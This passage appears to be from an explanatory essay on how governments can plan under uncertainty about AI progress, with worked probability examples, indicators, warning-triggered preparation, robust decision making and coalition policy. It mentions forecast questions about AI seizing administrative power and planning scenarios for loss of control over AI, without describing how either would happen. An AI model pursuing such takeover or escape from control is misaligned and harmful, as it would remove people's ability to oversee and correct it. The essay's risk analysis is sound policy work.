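P(harm) = Σ P(Wᵢ) × P(harm | Wᵢ),

where the last term is the chance of harm if world *i* comes about.

| World | Chance of the world | Chance of harm in it | Contribution to overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|
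| Slow | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Moderate | 45% | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Rapid | 25% | 60% | 15.0 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20.1%** |

An insurer who had to set a single price now would need the overall figure of 20.1%. But the rapid world accounts for three-quarters of that figure, even though it is the least likely of the three. Halving the danger in the rapid world would cut the overall figure by 7.5 percentage points, while making the slow world completely safe would cut it by only 0.6.

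Suppose also that the ministry has chosen an indicator, an observable sign that makes one world more likely than another. It will watch whether any government takes emergency control of a leading AI company within two years. It puts the chance of this at 10% in the slow world, 30% in the moderate one and 80% in the rapid one, or 36.5% overall. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of each world once a takeover (T) has happened:

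P(Wᵢ | T) = P(Wᵢ) × P(T | Wᵢ) / P(T).

For the rapid world this is 0.25 × 0.80 / 0.365, or about 55%.

| World | Before | If a takeover happens | If two years pass without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 8.2% | 42.5% |
| Moderate | 45% | 37.0% | 49.6% |
| Rapid | 25% | 54.8% | 7.9% |
| *Overall chance of harm* | *20.1%* | *36.7%* | *10.5%* |

The last row assumes that a takeover doesn't change the danger within each world. A real takeover might change it, since a government would presumably seize the company to make its AI safer or to use it as a weapon.

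The ministry can also update its probabilities before the two years are up, as Scoblic and Tetlock suggest. If forecasters raise the chance of a takeover from 36.5% to 60%, the ministry can average the last two columns with weights of 60% and 40%, which gives the rapid world a probability of 36%. This works only if the news that changed the forecasts affects the probabilities of the three worlds solely by changing the chance of a takeover.

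### Searching for good indicators

Good indicators are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a systematic way to search for them. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Participants then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. Some also named further events that would matter if the first ones had happened, so the results form a tree.

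The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information.

The invented example shows why the event's own probability matters. The ministry expects its estimate of harm to rise by 16.6 points if a takeover happens and fall by 9.6 if it doesn't, an average change of about 12 points. Another event that would raise the estimate to 60% but had only a 1% chance of happening would produce an average change of 0.8 points, so watching for it would usually be a waste of time.

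Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison favored the interview questions, because the platforms' users had picked the popular questions for their general interest rather than their bearing on extinction. Still, some interview questions did much better. One asked whether AI systems would take over administrative power in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, while a well-known bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test scored 0.27%.

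The top question, at 6.34%, asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. Even the best indicator would leave most of the uncertainty in place, and this one would arrive only after a disaster. The two groups also seemed to value different evidence, although the samples were small, so an event that changed one group's forecasts might not change the other's. Superforecasters learned most from concrete harms, while the specialists, who were much more worried, also cared about whether developers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI.

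### Worlds that overlap or leave gaps

The arithmetic works only if exactly one of the listed scenarios happens. Published scenarios rarely meet this condition because they are written to be vivid and different. For example, AI might outperform every scientist by 2030 while robots still struggle to unload a dishwasher. That future would have elements of both the rapid and slow scenarios in the economists' survey.

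Karger and colleagues dealt with this by asking which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match overall. Every future then belongs to one scenario, though people may disagree about which. Without such a rule, a planner can easily count the same future twice. In the invented example, mixed futures might have a 10% chance and belong to the moderate world. If the ministry also counts them in the rapid world, its estimate of harm rises from 20.1% to 26.1%.

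Leaving a world off the list causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war that cuts off the supply of chips, and that the three listed worlds share the other 90% in their original proportions. If a government would have a 90% chance of taking over an AI company during such a war, seeing a takeover should raise the probability of war to about 22% and that of the rapid world to 43%. A ministry without war on its list would put the rapid world at 55%, and no evidence could correct this, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the worlds on the list. Adding a world called "something else" helps, but the ministry would have to guess how likely each indicator is in a world that nobody has described.

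### Forecasts that nobody can score

The economists estimate an 86% chance that the world in 2030 will not match the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, nobody will learn whether growth under that scenario would have been 3.5% or 15%.

A better scoring rule can't test forecasts about what would happen in a scenario that never occurs. Suppose two forecasters both give rapid AI progress a 25% chance, but one puts the chance of harm in that scenario at 60% and the other at 20%. If progress turns out not to be rapid, they get the same logarithmic score, because both gave that outcome a 75% chance. Their scores don't reflect their disagreement about harm, even though it could matter more to policy than anything else they said.

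Researchers can still check whether a person's forecasts are consistent. Karger and colleagues made sure that each participant's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the conditional forecasts fitted the overall ones, and contacted people whose answers conflicted. This catches careless answers, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong in every scenario. McCaslin and colleagues suggest another check once their questions begin to resolve in 2030: whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. Those who don't either reported their predictions badly or are resisting the evidence.

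Forecasts can also change the events they describe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry organised itself to meet. If forecasters give harm a high probability in the rapid world and governments respond by preventing it, the forecasters will look too pessimistic even if they were right about what would otherwise have happened.

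### Indicators that fit every world

A dramatic event can be very weak evidence about which world is emerging. Suppose the ministry watches for record spending on data centres, which it considers 70% likely in the slow world, 75% in the moderate one and 80% in the rapid one. Seeing it would raise the probability of the rapid world from 25% to only about 27%. The size of an update depends on how much those three probabilities differ, which can't be judged from news reports.

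Good indicators can also become less informative over time. Forecasters in the existential risk tournament had to predict scores on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. When researchers introduced it in 2020, the leading model scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Once nearly every model does well, another good score is as consistent with a plateau in AI progress as with a take-off. Some scores may also have risen because the questions had leaked into the training data, which could happen in any scenario.

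The RAND report suggests watching the share of AI research that AI has automated and how deeply businesses have built AI into their work. These are better indicators, but as Anthropic's figures showed, the share of work that AI leads can jump even when progress is steady. The ministry would have to estimate how likely such a jump is in the slow and moderate scenarios before treating it as evidence of the rapid one.

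People are often bad at recognising important events as they happen. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they reported. According to Axios, no journalist wrote in 2012 about the original paper on CRISPR, a gene-editing method whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize eight years later. People who have just read a vivid scenario also tend to see signs of it everywhere. Writing down in advance how likely each indicator would be in each world gives some protection, because it is harder to reinterpret an event after committing to what it would mean.

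Updating this way doesn't prevent counting the same evidence twice. If a second indicator had the same probability as the takeover in each world, and was independent of it within each world, seeing both would raise the probability of the rapid world to 79%. But if the second indicator was an emergency law passed to authorise the takeover, it would add no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 55%.

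## What should a planner do when the middle outcome is unlikely?

A finance ministry that expects growth of either 2% or 15% can plan well without forecasting a rate in between. It can choose measures that help at either rate, wait for a warning, test its plans against many futures, pay for separate plans, or concentrate on the future where its efforts would make the most difference. All of these strategies depend on probabilities, but some depend on them much more than others.

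Planning for the single most likely outcome is usually a mistake too. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have the wrong plan about two times in three.

Ord also warns ministers not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't until the changes from AI have begun, and by then only crude responses will be left.

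### Measures that help in every world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a compromise between the rival views of AI is "unlikely to work", although policymakers naturally look for one. Some policies, such as making AI companies more transparent, reduce risk whichever view is right, so they require no compromise. Others reduce risk under one view but increase it under the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many users exposed to the same flaws in the same few models. Releasing models openly would do the reverse. A partial restriction could easily have both drawbacks, since it would still help the largest companies, and a single leaked model might defeat its purpose.

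Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when harm occurs. They describe three groups of "no regret" policies. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI against cyberattacks.

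Narayanan and Kapoor add a fourth group of policies, which includes open models and competition between regulators. These policies would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. This is hard to reconcile with their own principle that policies should at least do no harm if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Changing course is possible with a rule about competition, which a government can reverse, but not with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

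A more practical weakness of the first three groups is that governments tend not to fund them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI. But resilience measures like this need legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits.

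A measure can also help in every world but cost more than it saves in some of them. Suppose an early warning system costs 5 and prevents losses of 3 in the normal world and 40 in the transformative one. In the normal world, the government loses 2 by buying it. The system is worth buying only if the chance of the transformative world is above about 5%, so the government still needs a rough probability, though nearly everyone in the debate could agree that the chance is above that threshold.

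### Waiting for a warning

A government that doesn't want to pay for full preparation now could promise to prepare when it sees a warning. Suppose preparation costs 20 now or 35 in a hurry after a warning, and an unprepared country loses 100 in the transformative world. Suppose also that the warning has an 80% chance of arriving in time in that world, and that there are no false alarms.

In the normal world, waiting costs nothing. In the transformative world, it costs 35 if the warning arrives in time and 100 if it doesn't, for an average of

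0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 100 = 48.

If *p* is the probability of the transformative world, the expected cost of waiting is 48*p*, while preparing now costs 20. Waiting is cheaper when *p* is below 20/48, or about 42%. The option to wait for a warning roughly doubles the threshold for preparing now, which was 20% when the government had to choose at once between full preparation and none.

If the warning arrives in time in a fraction *r* of transformative worlds, the expected cost of waiting is *p*(100 − 65*r*). The less reliable the warning, the sooner the government should prepare:

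| Warning arrives in time | Average cost of waiting in the transformative world | Prepare now if the chance of that world is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 57% |
| 80% | 48 | 42% |
| 60% | 61 | 33% |
| 40% | 74 | 27% |
| Never | 100 | 20% |

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. If ministers respond to a timely warning three times out of four, an 80% chance of getting one gives only a 60% chance of a response, and they should prepare now at any probability above 33%.

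False alarms also make waiting less attractive. Suppose 10% of normal worlds produce one, and the government spends 35 for nothing. Waiting then costs 3.5 + 44.5*p*, and preparing now becomes the better choice when *p* is above about 37%, instead of 42%. When *p* is below about 6%, most alarms are false, and the government would do better to ignore them and never prepare.

Warnings may be least reliable in the worlds where they matter most. Ord points out in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that people learned to regulate cars and guns from the manageable harm that early versions did. If AI made five years of progress in one, society could skip the minor disasters that would have prompted it to act. Suppose half of transformative worlds arrive gradually, with a timely warning in 95% of them, and half arrive suddenly, with a timely warning in only 35%. The overall chance of a timely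 warning is then 65%, and the government should prepare now if *p* is above about 35%. An official who had studied only gradual technologies would have set that threshold near 50%.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They argue that recruiting experts, arranging secure tests of AI systems and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

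Suppose that in the example the groundwork costs 4, cuts the cost of late preparation from 35 to 25 and raises the reliability of the warning from 80% to 95%. The expected cost is then 4 + 28.75*p*. That is less than the cost of simply waiting when *p* is above about 21%, and less than the cost of full preparation, which is 20, when *p* is below about 56%. The groundwork doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it is worth its cost in this range because it makes a complete response possible later.

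Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such capacity. They say that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over. That holds only if the effect is enormous. Money and skilled officials are also limited, and a measure with a 5% chance of success may take them from one with a 20% chance.

### Writing the trigger

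Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already make promises of this form. Their safety policies require them to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back when it reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments use conditional controls too, because public policy "cannot depend on one forecast" of progress to 2030.

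The trigger can go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure would have required a new law. A regulator could have updated it faster, but small companies had wanted the certainty of a figure in the law, and voters have less control over a regulator than over a legislature.

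*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players must together contribute enough money to prevent a catastrophe. When nobody knows exactly how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it and understand the stakes, because each expects the others to hold back. AI companies that disagree about which capabilities are dangerous are in a similar position. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them. This is understandable, but it means that one company's failure could release the others from their promises.

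Mengesha suggests that a public authority should keep a register of such promises. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans listing what would make them act and what they would then do, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The authority could then discover before a crisis that two plans conflict, or that everyone is relying on somebody else. Companies have reason to resist, because vague promises leave them freer to bargain and change their minds.

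### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

The calculations for waiting assumed that the ministry knows how often the warning will arrive in time. The ministry can also treat that figure as unknown and look for values at which the plan fails. This is the idea behind robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed in the 2000s. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate. Analysts test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and find out what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again.

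Suppose the ministry considers waiting a failure if it costs more than 50 on average in the transformative world. The ministry knows that late preparation will cost at least 20, but not how much more, and it doesn't know how reliable the warning will be. A search would show that waiting fails if the warning has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in time, even if late preparation costs no more than early preparation. Waiting also fails if late preparation costs more than 50, even if the warning always arrives in time.

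With the original estimates, the plan only just passes, and it would fail if late preparation cost 38 instead of 35. After the groundwork, the cost of late preparation could rise from 25 to about 43 before the plan failed, even counting the 4 already spent. The ministry has learned which plan has more room for error without having to agree on the chance of the transformative world.

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, proposed using scenarios in a similar way for existential risk. The group argued that expert opinion on AI is a poor guide because experts disagree widely and change their answers when the question is reworded. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it also worried about the lack of similar past cases. It therefore recommended judging each strategy in several plausible futures, such as the nine formed by combining three dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty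 in making it safe. The combinations matter because a later date may be better if AI is hard to make safe and worse if it is easy.

The number of combinations grows very quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis describes one study whose five variables gave 486 combinations, and another whose 14 variables gave more than 15 million. The larger study used an expert survey to reduce these to four scenarios, so it relied on the expert forecasts that the method was supposed to avoid. Convergence Analysis also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely.

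Robust decision making can show the ministry that waiting fails when warnings are unreliable, but the ministry still has to judge how likely unreliable warnings are. Some planners try to avoid judging probabilities by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what they paid and what the best choice would have cost in the world that occurred. If the ministry prepares now, its regret is 20 in the normal world and zero in the transformative one. If it waits, its regret is zero in the normal world and averages 28 in the transformative one. Under this rule, the ministry would prepare now whatever the probabilities. Even if the transformative world had a 1% chance, the ministry would spend 20 to avoid an expected cost of 0.48.

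The choice of scenarios can also bias the result. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, so the list favoured defences against it. To avoid this bias in their pilot study, they used three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm was intended, and included a scenario for every combination of answers. They did this for four dangers: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the seizure of power. They then judged whether each of 13 government capabilities would help.

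Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first, at 32%. A planner who favours measures that help a little in every scenario can therefore neglect the few that would decide the outcome in the worst one.

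In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated to be irreplaceable. A government with only half of them would have little protection in those scenarios. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and considers the rankings tentative.

### Separate plans for separate worlds

If no single plan works well in every scenario, a government can fund several. In the interview, Ord returns to the volcano example. The volcano may erupt within a year, which is too soon to build defences, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But it may not erupt for ten years, so the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. Each plan is complete for one of these cases, whereas a compromise might be a lower bank of earth that takes five years to build, which would be unfinished if the volcano erupted early and too small if it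 erupted late.

Suppose a government has 20 to spend, and AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. An emergency programme costing 10 would prevent a loss of 60 if AI arrives early, and a slow reform of schools and welfare costing 10 would prevent a loss of 60 if it arrives late. Funding both prevents a loss of 60 either way. If spending all 20 on the emergency programme prevented a loss of 80 when AI arrived early and nothing when it arrived late, the average would be 40. A five-year programme that prevented no loss if AI arrived early would have to prevent more than 120 if it arrived late to do better than funding both.

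As with half preparation, splitting the budget works only because the first 10 spent on each plan does more good than the second 10. If each plan needed the full 20 to work at all, the government should choose one.

Ord thinks the portfolio should belong to the whole community of people working on AI, with individuals mostly specialising, so that somebody covers each plausible date. He used to think there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much influence. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A project that would do ten times as much good as the alternative if finished in time is worth starting even if it has a 50% chance of coming too late. People avoid such projects partly because they would feel foolish if AI made years of their work pointless,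 but that outcome wouldn't mean they were wrong to start.

Plans for a late arrival of transformative AI shouldn't assume that today's companies and governments will still be in charge. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten years away.

Portfolios work better for budgets than for laws. A government can fund research into both superintelligence and ordinary misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding an area where compromise is healthy. But a government can't both publish a model and keep it secret. When two plans conflict like this, the government has to choose one, or choose one for now and set a trigger for switching.

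### Putting effort where it changes most

The priority of each world depends on its probability multiplied by how much an extra person or pound would change there. A portfolio therefore doesn't have to match the probabilities, and an unlikely world can be the top priority.

One reader of *Broad Timelines* argued that most people working on AI risk should focus on early arrival. The reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader also argued that early arrival would be more dangerous, that few people are preparing for it, and that a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for. The reader expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, and thought work aimed at late arrival would less often be useful if AI came early.

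Ord accepts that worlds where AI arrives early are neglected and that governments should do more about them, but he suspects that specialists may now be betting on an early date rather than hedging. Another reader disagreed, saying that specialists do too much research that needs years to pay off and too little to slow AI down. Nobody seems to have counted how specialists divide their work, so it is hard to say who is right.

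The case for concentrating on one scenario weakens as more teams do so. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and the first team to work on it would cut the risk of disaster in that world by 5 percentage points, which lowers the overall risk by 1 point. Late arrival has an 80% chance, but a team working on it would cut the risk there by only 0.5 points, or 0.4 overall. The first team should therefore work on early arrival. If each further team there achieves half as much as the one before, the second still lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points, but the third would lower it by only 0.25 and should work on late arrival instead. If teams choose this way and take account of what others are doing, they will end up spread across both scenarios.

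Estimates of how much a planner's effort would achieve in each scenario are mostly guesses, and they are even harder to check than the probabilities. A planner who enjoys urgent work can easily persuade themselves that they would achieve the most in the urgent scenario.

### When a coalition needs a middle policy

The analysis above treats the government as a single planner, but laws need majorities. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock judged that a treaty banning frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future, whereas California and New York had already passed transparency laws. They argue that people who want stricter rules should support modest ones in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, which is another reason to seek wide agreement.

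A planner may do better to propose a weaker policy if it is more likely to pass. In the earlier example, the transformative world had a 50% chance, and the expected costs were 20 for full preparation, 50 for none, and 30 for half preparation that prevents 60% of the loss. Suppose full preparation has a 30% chance of passing, half preparation has a 90% chance, and a rejected proposal leads to no preparation. Proposing the full version then has an expected cost of 41, compared with 32 for the half version. The ministry should propose the full version only if its chance of passing is above 60%.

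But if half preparation prevents nothing, proposing it has an expected cost of 59, which is worse than proposing nothing. A coalition that halves every measure until all its members can accept it may produce this result. The members will also find it hard to correct because, as Winter and Bullock point out, regulation is difficult to change once in place.

A coalition can compromise better if each side accepts one of the other's complete measures, as long as the two don't cancel out. For example, sceptics might get faster approval for useful AI products, and worried members might get a properly funded team to test dangerous models.

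They can also agree on a trigger, and their disagreement helps them do so. Suppose a law would impose costs of 35 on industry if AI passed a certain test. A sceptic who gives that a 2% chance expects the law to cost 0.7, while a worried member who gives it 50% sees an even chance of strong protection. Both can vote for the law without changing their minds about AI. Much of their argument will then be about the wording of the test, and if AI passes it, industry will bear costs that the sceptics thought unlikely. The law should therefore name who decides whether the test has been met.
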